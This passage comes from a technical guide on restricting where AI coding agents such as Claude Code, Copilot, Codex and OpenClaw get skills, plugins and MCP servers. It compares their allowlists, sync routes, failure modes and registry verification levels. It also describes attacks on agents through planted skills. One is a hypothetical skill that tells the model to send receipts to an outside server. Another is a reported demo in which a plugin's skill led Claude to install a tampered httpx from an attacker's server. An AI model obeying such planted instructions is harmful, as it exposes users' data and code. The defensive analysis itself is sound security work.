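`--add-dir` isn't on the list of rejected flags. It mainly lets the agent work with files outside the project, but Claude Code also loads any skills in the added directory's `.claude/skills/`. A user can do the same mid-session with `/add-dir`. The skills lock blocks skills loaded this way, but it doesn't cover `--plugin-dir` because it doesn't affect most plugins, so a company needs both settings.

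The Claude desktop app passes some plugins to the sessions it starts. If a company deploys `disableSideloadFlags` to a laptop through device management or a file, coding sessions in the app start without those plugins and without the skills from the user's claude.ai account. Plugins from catalogues declared in the managed settings still load.

### Skills from the user's account

Users can create or turn on skills on the claude.ai website, and their organisation can provide others. Since version 2.1.273, Claude Code has downloaded these skills in any ordinary terminal session where the user signs in with that account. It puts them in `~/.claude/skills/synced/` and checks for changes about every ten minutes while the session is active, so a skill edited on the website can change in a running session without a restart. Presumably an intruder with access to the account could deliver a skill to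 all of the user's machines this way.

Claude Code applies more safeguards to synced skills than to local ones. In a terminal session, it doesn't run shell commands embedded in a synced skill's SKILL.md, and it removes control characters from the description, but the model still receives the skill's instructions.

Setting `syncClaudeAiSkills` to `false` or turning on the skills lock stops the downloads and stops Claude Code from loading skills it has already synced. Plugins from the account have a separate setting, `syncClaudeAiPlugins`, which is probably needed even with the skills lock on, because the only plugins the lock is documented to block are those in skills folders.

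Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's machines also load the account's skills, but Anthropic says these sessions don't read the organisation's device policies or the policy in the web console. The organisation has to manage skills for these sessions on claude.ai, where it can turn skills off for everyone.

### Skills from MCP servers

Since version 2.1.331, Claude Code can load skills from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard. The server supplies each skill's text, so its operator can probably change a skill without anyone installing an update. Anthropic doesn't scan these skills, and advises administrators to allow them only if they trust the servers their members add.

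For Team and Enterprise members who sign in to claude.ai with `/login`, skills from MCP servers are off by default. Other kinds of sign-in follow separate rules, so an administrator who wants the skills off everywhere needs to set `disableDirectMcpSkills` to `true`. The servers' tools remain available. Setting it to `false` allows the skills for eligible Team and Enterprise organisations.

The setting doesn't apply to connectors, which are the MCP servers that a user attaches through claude.ai. An organisation owner controls their skills with the "Skills over MCP" switch on the website. The skills lock doesn't block skills from connectors either, though it does block skills from servers that users and projects add. Setting `disableClaudeAiConnectors` to `true` stops Claude Code from fetching connectors, but the agent then loses their tools as well as their skills.

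An administrator can also restrict the servers themselves with `allowedMcpServers`. Users can add entries to that list in their own settings unless the administrator sets `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`.

### What an approved path proves

Some companies would rather approve a folder than ban local files altogether. An allowlist can do this with a path pattern such as `^/opt/approved/`, which permits any catalogue in that folder. The path doesn't show who wrote the files, so the folder is only as trustworthy as the least trustworthy person or program that can write to it.

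On Linux and macOS, permission to delete or rename a file normally comes from the directory that contains it, so anyone who can write to `/opt/approved/design/` can replace a read-only SKILL.md. Similarly, someone who can write to `/opt/approved/` could replace the whole `design` folder. For the path to be good evidence that a skill was approved, only administrators should be able to write to any directory along it. On most Linux systems, `namei -l /opt/approved/design` prints the owner and permissions of each directory.

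Even when a folder's permissions are perfect, its safety depends on how files get into it. If a nightly job with administrator rights copies a GitHub repository into `/opt/approved/`, anyone who can push to that repository can effectively write to the folder. The company is then trusting a remote source that its policy doesn't mention, because the allowlist entry names only the local path.

Symbolic links, which are small files that redirect a program to another location, cause another problem. Anthropic says an entry in the personal, project or company-managed skills folder can link to a directory elsewhere on the disk, and Claude Code reads SKILL.md from there. If an administrator adds a link from the managed folder to a developer's home directory, the skill counts as the company's, but the developer can edit it at any time.

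Linking to skill files stored elsewhere is a normal way to set up skills. Notis, a service that syncs skills between agents, keeps the real files in its own folder and places links to them in the skill folders of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A user who lists `~/.claude/skills/` sees familiar names, but Notis maintains the linked files.

Links can probably get past the allowlist's path patterns as well. Claude Code applies the allowlist before it touches the file system, so it presumably compares the path as the user typed it, without checking where a link leads. A link at `/opt/approved/new` would then match the pattern even if it led to a downloads folder. To prevent this, the company has to restrict write permission on `/opt/approved/`, which controls who can create links there. A digest of the reviewed files would be better evidence than the path.

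### A stricter policy

This policy permits one company catalogue and closes most of the other routes:

```json
{
  "strictKnownMarketplaces": [
    { "source": "github", "repo": "acme-corp/approved-plugins" }
  ],
  "strictPluginOnlyCustomization": ["skills"],
  "disableSideloadFlags": true,
  "syncClaudeAiPlugins": false,
  "disableDirectMcpSkills": true
}
```

Under the policy, developers lose the skills they wrote for themselves and the ones their team keeps in its repositories, so a company might reasonably start with the allowlist and `disableSideloadFlags`, and add the skills lock once it has moved its useful skills into the catalogue.

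The route that delivers the policy also matters. Claude Code obeys a `true` for `disableDirectMcpSkills`, or a `false` for either sync setting, through any administrator route. The skills lock and `disableSideloadFlags` aren't on Anthropic's list of settings that work this way. If they are set in a file and the web console also delivers a policy, Claude Code ignores them by default, just as it ignores an allowlist in that file.

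| Route | What Claude Code does by default | What closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary skill in the personal folder | Loads it in every project on the machine | Skills lock |
| Ordinary skill in a project | Loads it; interactive sessions ask about trust in a new folder | Skills lock |
| Plugin in either skills folder | Loads it; in a project, only after the user trusts the folder | Any allowlist without a `skills-dir` entry, a `skills-dir` entry in the blocklist, or any `strictPluginOnlyCustomization` lock |
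| `--add-dir` or `/add-dir` | Loads the directory's skills for that session | Skills lock |
| `--plugin-dir`, `--plugin-url` or `CLAUDE_CODE_PLUGIN_DIRS` | Loads the plugin for that session | `disableSideloadFlags: true` |
| Skills from a claude.ai account | Downloads them when the user signs in with that account | `syncClaudeAiSkills: false` or the skills lock |
| Plugins from a claude.ai account | Downloads them when the user signs in with that account | `syncClaudeAiPlugins: false` |
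| Skills from MCP servers that users or projects add | Doesn't load them for Team and Enterprise members who use `/login`; other sign-ins vary | `disableDirectMcpSkills: true` or the skills lock |
| Skills from claude.ai connectors | Follows the organisation's setting on claude.ai | The "Skills over MCP" switch, or `disableClaudeAiConnectors: true`, which also removes the connectors' tools |
| Catalogue in a local folder | Lets users add it | An allowlist with no entry that matches the path |

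## Does approving a catalogue approve everything it leads to?

Approving a catalogue approves nearly everything in it, including plugins from sources the administrator has never heard of. Claude Code's allowlist covers only the catalogue's own address, and each plugin listed there has a separate one. A company can therefore allow a single catalogue, block every other route, and still not control where its plugins come from.

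### Two addresses for every plugin

Anthropic distinguishes the marketplace source, where Claude Code gets the catalogue file, from the plugin source, where it gets an individual plugin. Suppose Acme's allowlist has one entry, `acme-corp/approved-plugins`, and the catalogue in that repository looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "acme-tools",
  "owner": { "name": "Acme Platform Team" },
  "plugins": [
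    { "name": "code-review",
      "source": "./plugins/code-review" },
    { "name": "pdf-tools",
      "source": { "source": "github", "repo": "paperworks/pdf-tools" } },
    { "name": "release-notes",
      "source": { "source": "npm", "package": "release-notes-plugin",
                  "version": "^2.0.0" } },
    { "name": "diagrams",
      "source": { "source": "archive",
                  "url": "https://downloads.example.net/diagrams.zip" } },
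    { "name": "sdk-helper",
      "source": { "source": "command",
                  "command": "sdk-tool claude-plugin-path" } }
  ]
}
```

A developer can install all five plugins, but only `code-review` is in the repository that Acme approved. For the other four, Claude Code goes to another company's GitHub account, the npm registry, a web server, and a program on the developer's own machine. If the developer tried to add `paperworks/pdf-tools` as a catalogue, Claude Code would refuse.

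The blocklist also applies to catalogues, so an entry for `paperworks/*` presumably wouldn't stop anyone from installing `pdf-tools` through Acme's catalogue. According to Anthropic, setting `pdf-tools@acme-tools` to `false` under `enabledPlugins` in managed settings does block installation, but the catalogue's maintainer could list the same repository again under a different name.

There is a reasonable case for this design. A catalogue's maintainers know its plugins better than the administrator who writes the policy, and a policy that listed every plugin's repository would need an edit whenever one moved. But the design relies heavily on reviewing changes to the catalogue. The `pdf-tools` entry contains only an address with no fixed version, so Paperworks' later changes never go through that review.

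When a company distributes plugins through the organisation settings on claude.ai, Anthropic accepts only folders inside the catalogue's repository and git-based source types. The last three entries in Acme's file wouldn't work there, but the catalogue could still include a plugin from a stranger's public repository.

### Plugins that a command produces

The `command` source is meant for tools that build a plugin on demand, such as an editor that adapts its plugin to the current project. Claude Code runs a shell command specified in the catalogue on the user's machine, and the command prints the path of a folder that contains the plugin.

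Claude Code shows the user the exact command and runs it only after they accept it. It then re-runs the command in the background once per session and installs the result if it has changed. If the catalogue's maintainer edits the command, Claude Code stops running it until the user accepts the new text.

That protects the user against a changed command but not against changed output. An update to `sdk-tool` can make the same command, `sdk-tool claude-plugin-path`, print the path to a folder with different skills. In an automated setup script, the `--yes` option accepts the command, so possibly nobody reads it. A catalogue entry can also specify "link" mode, in which Claude Code uses the folder in place and doesn't hash the files. Any program that can write to that folder can then change the plugin.

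An administrator can turn off command sources with `disableCommandPluginSources`, which works only in managed settings:

| Value | Effect |
|---|---|
| `true` | Claude Code never runs these commands, and stops loading plugins that it already installed from them |
| `false` | Claude Code permits command sources, even if the company restricts hooks |
| Not set | Claude Code follows `allowManagedHooksOnly`, a setting that mostly limits hooks to those the company deploys; if that is on, command sources are off |

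A company that has only an allowlist therefore permits command sources. An administrator who adds the value `false` as a harmless-looking default can easily allow something that `allowManagedHooksOnly` had blocked. Older versions of Claude Code aren't a problem, because the setting and the source type both arrived in version 2.1.229 and earlier versions can't install these plugins.

Since version 2.1.238, the same setting has also blocked `headersHelper`, a command that prints login details for downloading a catalogue or a zip file from a private server. Claude Code makes an exception for catalogues declared in the managed settings. It doesn't seem to have a similar setting for npm packages, zip files or outside repositories.

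### The chain behind one plugin

Suppose the `pdf-tools` plugin contains the PDF skill and a small Node.js program. The skill tells the model to install pdfplumber, a Python package, and to look up the field names of a tax form on a government website. By the time the agent has filled in one form, it has relied on five separate groups of people:

| Link | Who can change it | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
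| Acme's catalogue | Staff who can push to its repository | `strictKnownMarketplaces`, which compares the address |
| The plugin's repository | Paperworks' developers | No source policy; `enabledPlugins` can block the plugin by name |
| Node.js packages that the plugin needs | The maintainers of those packages and of everything they depend on | A company package server, if npm uses one |
| pdfplumber and its dependencies | Their maintainers | Rules on commands such as `pip install`, or a company package server |
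| The web page with the field names | Whoever runs the website | Rules on which domains the agent may contact |

The allowlist applies only to the first row. Claude Code installs eligible Node.js packages along with the plugin, so the developer may not know they exist. The developer might notice `pip install pdfplumber`, especially if the agent asks for permission, but approving that command also approves whatever packages pdfplumber depends on.

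According to Anthropic, a plugin's manifest, `plugin.json`, can name an MCP server bundle at an `https://` address, which adds another file from another host. Claude Code does have a relevant policy here, `allowedMcpServers`, which also applies to servers that come with plugins.

Plugins can require other plugins too, and Claude Code is stricter about these. Anthropic says that by default Claude Code won't install a required plugin from a different catalogue unless the user already has that plugin installed and enabled. Acme's maintainers can permit a partner's catalogue by listing it under `allowCrossMarketplaceDependenciesOn`. The partner can't extend that permission to other catalogues, because Claude Code reads the list only from the catalogue the user is installing from.

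This stops Paperworks from editing its manifest to bring in a plugin from an unfamiliar catalogue. Paperworks can still require any other plugin in Acme's catalogue, and since version 2.1.319 automatic updates can install newly added requirements. Claude Code won't install a plugin with a command source this way. The result is a little odd, since Acme's catalogue needs explicit permission to use a plugin from another catalogue but can list one from a stranger's repository without it.

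### Dependency confusion

All the sources above have explicit addresses. When a user or model asks for something by name and several sources are available, the program needs a rule for choosing between them. A bad rule lets a stranger substitute their own software for a company's private software.

The security researcher Alex Birsan described this attack in *Dependency Confusion* (2021). He started with a PayPal file that listed the packages one of the company's programs needed. Some weren't on the public npm registry, so they were probably internal. Birsan published packages publicly under names like these, with code that reported back when they were installed. The code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. One cause was an option in pip, Python's package installer, that makes it search an internal index and the public one together. If both have a package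 with the requested name, pip installs the one with the higher version number.

The same thing could happen with a skill. Suppose Acme keeps version 1.4.0 of `acme-expense-report` on an internal registry, and its agents use a loader that also searches a public registry.

1. An engineer accidentally publishes a configuration file that mentions `acme-expense-report`.
2. An attacker sees the name and uploads a skill called `acme-expense-report` to the public registry as version 99.0.0.
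3. A developer asks for the latest version. The loader finds 1.4.0 on one registry and 99.0.0 on the other, and installs 99.0.0.
4. The attacker's SKILL.md explains how to file expenses, and also tells the model to send a copy of each receipt to an outside server.

A source allowlist doesn't help, because both registries are on it. The outcome depends on the loader's rule:

| Rule | What the developer gets |
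|---|---|
| Highest version wins | The attacker's skill |
| First source wins, public registry first | The attacker's skill, even if its version number is lower |
| First source wins, internal registry first | Acme's skill, unless the internal registry is down and the loader moves on to the public one |
| Refuse if two sources have the name | An error, so the attacker can at least stop Acme's developers from installing the skill |
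| One fixed source for each name | Acme's skill |

Claude Code mostly follows the last rule, since an install command in Anthropic's format names both the plugin and its catalogue. If a plugin requires another by name alone, Claude Code looks for it in the same catalogue. Claude Code is looser with plugins it downloaded from the user's claude.ai account. If one of these requires a plugin from a particular catalogue, a plugin of the same name from the account can satisfy the requirement, and a substitute that states no version passes any version check.

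The npm entry in Acme's catalogue is a more likely problem. It gives the package name `release-notes-plugin` but no registry, so Claude Code uses whatever registry npm uses on that machine, typically the public one. If Acme publishes the package only on its internal server, a new, unconfigured laptop would look for it in the public registry. An attacker who had claimed the name there could publish version 2.99.0 and have it accepted, though not 99.0.0, because `^2.0.0` accepts only versions that start with 2. Acme can prevent this by adding `"registry": "https://npm.example.com"` to the entry.

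By default, OpenClaw uses the npm sources declared for a plugin first and the ClawHub sources second, according to its documentation. Users can choose ClawHub by writing `clawhub:` before the package name.

### A skill that picks the package source

A malicious skill that can tell the agent where to get packages doesn't need a confusing name. *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (Abutbul, 2026) describes a demonstration for the security firm Prompt Security in which a developer added an unofficial catalogue to Claude Code, installed a plugin advertised as a "Python Dependency Helper", and later asked Claude to add httpx, a popular package for making web requests.

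Claude used the plugin's skill, which had it install an altered version of httpx from a server the attacker controlled. The skill then updated the project's dependency list so that the altered version would persist. The example code worked normally. According to Abutbul, the only visible sign would have been an unusual address in the routine output. He adds that a package like this could steal passwords and keys from environment variables.

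An allowlist would have stopped this demonstration at the start, because the developer had to add an unofficial catalogue. But the attack would work just as well from an approved catalogue. If an intruder gained control of Paperworks' repository, they could put the same instructions in `pdf-tools`. Abutbul doesn't report how many times the test ran, so it is hard to tell how reliably a model would follow such a skill.

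Removing the plugin leaves the altered package installed. The project's dependency list also still leads to it, so colleagues who install from that list could get it too. To repair the damage, someone has to correct the list and reinstall the package from the official index.

### Code outside the reviewed files

A flaw in OpenClaw, CVE-2026-53810, let a package pass a scan and then run code that the scan hadn't covered, as Corgea's *OpenClaw's marketplace runtime extension metadata could point at unscanned payloads* describes. During installation, OpenClaw scanned a plugin's entry points, the files where its code was supposed to start. At runtime, it used the package's own metadata to find the code to load. OpenClaw didn't check that the metadata led to the files it had scanned, as SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53810* explains.

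A malicious publisher could therefore put harmless code in the entry points and have the metadata load a hidden file. That file would run with the permissions of OpenClaw's gateway, the central process the agent depends on. The attack required a trusted operator to install the package, but the clean scan might well have made them more likely to do so.

OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.5.18. For anyone who couldn't update, SecureLayer7 recommended turning off the feature if possible and installing plugins only from trusted sources. According to its current documentation, OpenClaw scans the plugin's whole npm project, including packages npm places beside the plugin, before trusting the installation.

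### Shortening the chain

**Acme could keep plugins inside the catalogue's repository** by copying Paperworks' files there and changing the entry's source to `./plugins/pdf-tools`. Acme's staff could then read every change to the plugin before merging it. A short automated check could also reject any catalogue entry whose source doesn't begin with `./`, which would rule out the npm, archive and command sources too.

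The drawback of copying is that someone has to copy over each update, including security fixes, and a neglected copy can become more dangerous than the original. Developers also have to add the catalogue from git or a local folder, because if they use a direct link to the catalogue file, Claude Code downloads only that file and can't find the plugins. Reviewers need to check git submodules (links from one repository to another), since Claude Code fetches the ones inside a plugin's folder. For a company with a few dozen plugins, copying is probably still the best option, though it does nothing about packages or web pages.

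**Acme can define the plugin's components in its catalogue.** By default, Claude Code takes the list of skills, hooks and other components from the plugin's own manifest, so Paperworks could add a hook in its next release. If Acme's entry sets `"strict": false`, the entry is supposed to be the whole definition, and Acme has to keep it up to date. The plugin fails to load if its manifest conflicts with the entry, so it can break for everyone when the author reorganises it.

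The list of skills also protects less than its description suggests. Paperworks could still rewrite the text of any skill on the list. According to Anthropic's reference, Claude Code normally scans a plugin's standard `skills/` folder as well as the paths listed for it, so a new skill in that folder may load without being on the list. An administrator should test this before relying on the list. Only the listed skills load when the plugin's source is the root of the catalogue's repository and the entry lists particular subfolders that exist.

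A company can run an **internal package proxy**, a server that fetches packages from public registries, keeps copies, and can refuse unwanted packages. The proxy covers the Node.js packages and pdfplumber, which no catalogue setting does. The company has to maintain the server, and developers may have to wait for new packages.

The proxy also needs careful configuration. Birsan found that Artifactory, a widely used package server, could choose a public package over an internal one because the public version number was higher. The proxy should therefore never look for internal names on public registries. A skill like Abutbul's can also bypass the default proxy setting in pip or npm by giving a different address in the install command, so the company has to block direct connections to other package servers. Even then, an attacker could host a package on a general-purpose site that developers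 need, such as GitHub.

**Each name should have one fixed source.** Install commands and requirements for Claude Code plugins should always include the catalogue's name. For npm, every entry should either give the registry or use a name such as `@acme/release-notes`, where only the owner of `@acme` can publish on the public registry. Acme should register that owner name publicly even if it never publishes there. Fixing the source takes little work, but if the internal registry goes down, installations fail until it comes back, and an engineer in a hurry may add the public registry as a fallback.

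## How do other agent products restrict sources?

GitHub Copilot restricts catalogues in much the same way as Claude Code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a strict rule for MCP servers, but OpenAI's guides describe no equivalent for catalogues. OpenClaw leaves more of the choice to whoever runs it. The products also behave differently when they can't download the company's policy, and in the worst case an agent runs without an allowlist.

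### Copilot's catalogue allowlist

In June 2026, GitHub released the allowlist setting `strictKnownMarketplaces` as a public preview for the VS Code editor and Copilot's command-line tool. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) announced the full release of the settings file on 1 July, with the allowlist among its supported settings. Later that month, GitHub (2026) extended support for the file to the Copilot desktop app and the cloud agent, which works on tasks remotely.

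As in Claude Code, an empty list blocks every catalogue. According to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*, any list also turns off the catalogues that come with Copilot unless the list includes them. An entry can be a GitHub repository, another git address, a web address, an npm package, a local file or folder, or a pattern for hosts or paths. The reference gives the fields of each entry, but its matching rules are less detailed than Anthropic's. A company that copies its list from Claude Code should therefore test it, especially any entry that names a branch or tag.

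The policy is usually stored in `copilot/managed-settings.json`, in a repository named `.github-private`. This gives the company a history of every change and lets it require a review, but anyone who can push to the default branch can change the allowlist for everybody. An administrator can mark the list as `overridable`, which lets particular teams have their own. A team's list replaces the company's list, so it can include sources that the company's list leaves out.

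GitHub (2026) announced on 8 July that administrators can also deliver the settings through device management or a file on each machine. Device management settings take precedence over server settings in Copilot, but the reverse is true in Claude Code. If a company has an old, broad allowlist in device management for both products and then publishes a narrow one through both servers, Claude Code will switch to the narrow list and Copilot will keep using the broad one.

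A policy from GitHub's server also depends on the account the developer signs in with. If a developer gets Copilot from two companies, the policy may not appear until they select the right company under "Usage billed to", according to GitHub's *Configuring enterprise-managed settings*. Settings on the device apply whichever account the developer uses. A separate VS Code device policy, `ChatApprovedAccountOrganizations`, keeps the editor's AI features off until the developer signs in with an account from an approved organisation.

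Copilot fetches the server's policy at sign-in and refreshes it about every hour. The cloud agent picks up changes with its next task. Copilot applies the allowlist when someone installs a plugin and again before it refreshes a catalogue or updates a plugin. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to turn on automatic updates for individual catalogues. GitHub's *Enterprise-managed settings now support autoUpdate for plugin marketplaces* (2026) confirms that the allowlist still applies to these updates. As in Claude Code, administrators can turn off an installed plugin with `enabledPlugins`.

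### Copilot's two ways to restrict MCP servers

In the older method, a company runs its own MCP registry and Copilot accepts only the servers listed in it. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for Copilot in JetBrains, Eclipse, and Xcode* (2025) announced this for those three programming environments in October 2025, and GitHub's *Copilot CLI supports custom registry based MCP allowlists* (2026) announced it for the command-line tool in April. Copilot checks only whether a server's name or ID matches the registry, not where the server comes from. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* warns that users can bypass the check by editing a configuration file. The feature is still in preview, and GitHub's *MCP server usage in your company* describes it as "not prioritized for development".

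GitHub now recommends `allowedMcpServers`, a managed setting that became generally available on 6 August. For example:

```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    { "serverCommand": ["npx", "acme-docs-mcp@1.4.0"] }
  ]
}
```

The first entry permits remote servers under one web address. The second permits a local server that Copilot starts with exactly this command and these arguments. (`npx` downloads and runs npm packages.) GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) calls a third kind of entry, `serverName`, a convenience and "not a security control".

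Copilot standardizes web addresses before comparing them. It converts the host to lower case, removes default port numbers, and decodes percent-encoded characters, so `%65vil` becomes `evil`. A `*` in the host can't match past the next slash. These rules prevent some of the mistakes people make with regular expressions and make harmless spelling differences less likely to block an approved server.

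If several policies contain an MCP allowlist, a server must be on all of them to run. A server on any policy's blocklist is blocked, unless it is one of GitHub's own built-in servers. Unlike the catalogue allowlist, the MCP allowlist controls which servers may run, so removing an entry should also stop a server that a developer has already set up.

A company can use a registry and an allowlist together. Since VS Code 1.145, the allowlist has taken priority for the servers the editor manages, according to Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments*. VS Code blocks a server listed only in the registry and permits one listed only on the allowlist.

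In Copilot's cloud sessions, the allowlist doesn't apply to MCP servers that a repository defines for its custom agents. GitHub suggests using the firewall for cloud sessions to block the domains that such a server needs in order to start.

### Why a name is weak evidence

An MCP server's name is just a label chosen by whoever writes the configuration file. Suppose Acme allows a server by the name `acme-docs`, and a developer copies configuration from a forum that defines a server with that name but runs `npx helpful-docs-mcp`, a stranger's package. A rule that checks only the name would allow it, but the command rule above blocks it because the package is different.

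A registry can check who owns a name before listing it, but this check doesn't help if the agent takes the name from the user's own file. OpenClaw's workspace-plugin flaw, CVE-2026-43571, came from a similar reliance on names.

A command is better evidence than a name, but it still doesn't fix what the program contains:

| What the rule compares | Stranger's server under an approved name | New release of an approved package | Altered program at an approved path |
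|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Exact command | Refused | Runs if the command asks for the latest version | Runs |
| Digest of the program | Refused | Refused until someone approves it | Refused |

GitHub's example policy permits `npx @playwright/mcp@latest` by exact match, but the program this command runs can change whenever the package's maintainers publish a release. Replacing `latest` with a version number would remove most of this risk.

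Copilot's three kinds of entry don't include a digest, and Codex's rules use only commands and web addresses. A digest would be a nuisance to maintain because every update would need a new approval. It also couldn't cover a remote server, whose code never reaches the user's machine. For remote servers, a web address is probably the best identifier an allowlist can use, and the company has to trust whoever operates the server.

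### Codex and requirements.toml

Codex keeps its restrictions in `requirements.toml`, which users can't override. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, as it stood in June 2026, describes three layers, in this order:

1. Requirements from OpenAI's servers, for people who sign in with a ChatGPT Business or Enterprise account.
2. Requirements that a company deploys to Macs through device management.
3. A file on the machine, such as `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` on Linux.

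Codex combines these field by field. If the cloud layer sets a field, even to an empty list, the lower layers can't change it, but they can fill in any field that it leaves out. An unrelated cloud policy therefore can't disable an allowlist in a file, although it can by default in Claude Code. Within the cloud layer, an administrator can write different requirements for different groups of users, but somebody who belongs to two groups gets only the first matching set. If the first set covers only file access and the second contains the MCP allowlist, that user doesn't get the allowlist from the cloud.

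An MCP allowlist for Codex looks like this:

```toml
[mcp_servers.acme-docs]
identity = { command = "/opt/acme/bin/docs-mcp" }

[mcp_servers.acme-search]
identity = { url = "https://mcp.example.com/search" }
```

Codex enables an MCP server only if its name and identity both match the same allowlist entry. An unapproved program named `acme-docs` fails because its command doesn't match. The approved program also fails under another name, but requiring the name adds little protection because anyone trying to bypass the list can use the approved name. If the `mcp_servers` section is present but empty, Codex disables every MCP server.

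Approving a command that can start many different programs may be risky. OpenAI says that Codex matches the command but doesn't mention the arguments. If Codex ignores them, an entry named `acme-docs` with the command `npx` would let a user run any npm package under that name. It is safer to approve a small program that starts only one server, as in the example, and to make sure users can't overwrite it. Copilot doesn't have this problem because it compares every argument.

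None of this restricts where skills come from. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Package your plugin* explained how users could add a catalogue from a GitHub repository, another git address or a local folder. Neither of these OpenAI guides describes a setting that limits which catalogues users can add, so an administrator should check the current list of settings before promising anyone that Codex has a catalogue allowlist. Setting `features.plugin_sharing = false` only stops people from publishing plugins to the company's ChatGPT workspace, not from adding catalogues.

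Codex has some protection against what a plugin contains. It ignores a plugin's hooks until the user has reviewed and trusted them, and it doesn't run a package's installation scripts when it downloads a plugin from npm. These measures limit code that would run automatically, but they don't stop a malicious SKILL.md.

### OpenClaw's order of sources

OpenClaw's default preference for npm over ClawHub doesn't forbid either source. It applies only at installation, so it doesn't affect plugins already in the workspace.

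OpenClaw often runs on its user's own machine, where the same person may write the rules and install the plugins. That is reasonable for a hobbyist, but a company that wants to restrict its staff has to control something outside the agent, such as the machine's file permissions or which package servers it can reach. These controls don't depend on OpenClaw downloading a policy, so they keep working when the policy server is down.

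### When the policy doesn't arrive

An agent may be unable to fetch its policy from a server because of an outage, a firewall or a lack of internet access. An agent that keeps running without the policy fails open, and one that stops fails closed. Failing open lets people keep working, but anyone who can block the server's web address can disable the allowlist, and developers can often do that on their own laptops. Failing closed prevents this but stops every developer from using the agent when the vendor's server is down. Many agents compromise by caching the last policy they received. The cached restrictions still apply during an outage, but the agent may still allow a source that the company removed an hour ago.

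In June 2026, OpenAI's documentation described Codex as failing open. If Codex had no valid cached copy of its cloud requirements and several attempts to download them failed, it continued without them. The code may already have been stricter. According to *Commit graph* (2026), a copy of the project's change history, on 27 February a contributor named alexsong-oai made the command-line tool fail closed. The change did not cover Codex's app server, but a note indicated that this would follow later. The documentation was most likely out of date, though somebody could also have reversed the change. An administrator can check which behavior applies by starting Codex on a test machine with no cached copy and OpenAI's policy server blocked.

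A company can protect itself by also putting its MCP allowlist in the system file, because if the cloud layer is missing, Codex still applies the layers below it.

Claude Code fails open by default, at least on a machine with no cached policy, because it starts without waiting for the server. If an administrator turns on `forceRemoteSettingsRefresh`, it waits for a fresh copy of the policy and exits if it can't get one. PromptArmor, a security vendor, described this behavior in mid-2026 in its *Complete Settings File Builder for Admins*, a tool for writing these policies.

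Copilot has a setting of the same name. It makes the command-line tool and the desktop app restrict the affected operations until a policy download succeeds, when they could otherwise fall back on an older cached policy. VS Code blocks Copilot's features altogether. GitHub notes that the setting has no effect on a newly installed client that hasn't received it, so an administrator has to deliver it through device management or a file to cover the first start. The same is probably true of Claude Code.

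No such setting helps when the policy file is missing. GitHub's setup guide warns that machines that don't receive the file are unrestricted. The agent can't distinguish a laptop that the IT department missed from one at a company with no policy. Copilot is stricter when MCP rules arrive but contain mistakes, and blocks servers if it can't interpret the configuration.

### Running several agents at once

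A company that uses all three coding agents has to write and deploy a separate policy for each. Even two files with the same name go in different folders:

| | Claude Code | Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy file on Linux | `/etc/claude-code/managed-settings.json` | `/etc/github-copilot/managed-settings.json` | `/etc/codex/requirements.toml` |
| Highest-ranked route | Anthropic's server or the company's gateway | Device management | OpenAI's server |
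| Catalogue allowlist | `strictKnownMarketplaces` | `strictKnownMarketplaces` | None described in OpenAI's guides |
| MCP allowlist | `allowedMcpServers` | `allowedMcpServers` | `mcp_servers` |

VS Code can run Claude and Codex sessions, but they can't enforce Copilot's managed settings, so Microsoft disables them by default whenever such settings apply. Adding a plugin allowlist for Copilot may therefore make Claude disappear from developers' editors. Since VS Code 1.147, `vscode.allowedHarnesses` can re-enable these sessions, but they then run without Copilot's plugin and MCP controls. The company should have a working Claude Code or Codex policy before it makes that exception.

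Plugin catalogues are easier to share between products than the policies that restrict them. For example, the ChatGPT desktop app can read a catalogue from a repository's `.claude-plugin/marketplace.json`, the same location Claude Code uses. If a company blocks that repository in Claude Code, the repository's plugins might still be available in ChatGPT.

The three agents have no common policy format. One candidate is `apm-policy.yml`, the policy file for APM, a package manager for skills, plugins and MCP servers. The consultancy Xebia describes a policy that passes from enterprise to organisation to repository, and each level can tighten the rules but not loosen them. APM also records hashes of what it installs, and a company can run APM's audit command on proposed code changes. But APM presumably controls only what people install through it. A developer who types `/plugin marketplace add`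 in Claude Code would bypass it, so the company would still need each agent's own allowlist.

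## What makes a registry "verified"?

A company that allowlists a registry is relying on whatever that registry checks before it lists a skill. The word "verified" doesn't settle what those checks are, because registries use it for at least five different things:

| What "verified" can mean | Evidence needed | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name control: the publisher controls the name they publish under | A login, or a record that only a domain's owner could create | The owner may be a stranger with a convincing name |
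| Identity: the publisher is a known person or company | Company documents, a contract, or a call to the company | Known companies make mistakes, and attackers steal their logins |
| Review: someone examined the contents | A record of who or what examined which version | The reviewer can miss something, and the next version may skip review |
| Provenance: the files came from the stated source code | A build record signed by the build system | The source code may itself be malicious |
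| Integrity: the files haven't changed since approval | A digest from the time of approval, and a program that compares it | The files may have been bad when someone approved them |

Suppose a stranger opens a GitHub account named `paperworks-official` and publishes a malicious PDF skill from it. The stranger controls that name, the files come from the stated repository, and nobody has altered them since, so only a check of identity or contents could catch the skill. If an intruder instead steals the real Paperworks' login and publishes a new version, the name and identity checks both pass. Acme then has to rely on a review of the new version or on a digest pinned to the old one.

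### The OpenSSF levels

Package registries had these problems long before skills existed, so their standards make a useful yardstick. The main one comes from a working group of the OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation. Cable and Steindler (2024), in *Principles for Package Repository Security*, define four levels, from 0 (very little security) to 3 (advanced). CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, helped publish them and describes them as voluntary. The requirements that matter most for skills are these:

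- At level 1, a registry verifies email addresses, supports multi-factor login, and takes some step against names that imitate other packages. Its install tool can fix a dependency to one version or digest.
- At level 2, it requires multi-factor login for its most important packages and scans for known malware. Nobody can replace a published version, or reuse the name and version of a deleted one.
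- At level 3, it requires multi-factor login for every maintainer, supports trusted publishing and build provenance, and publishes a log of events so that outsiders can spot anything odd.

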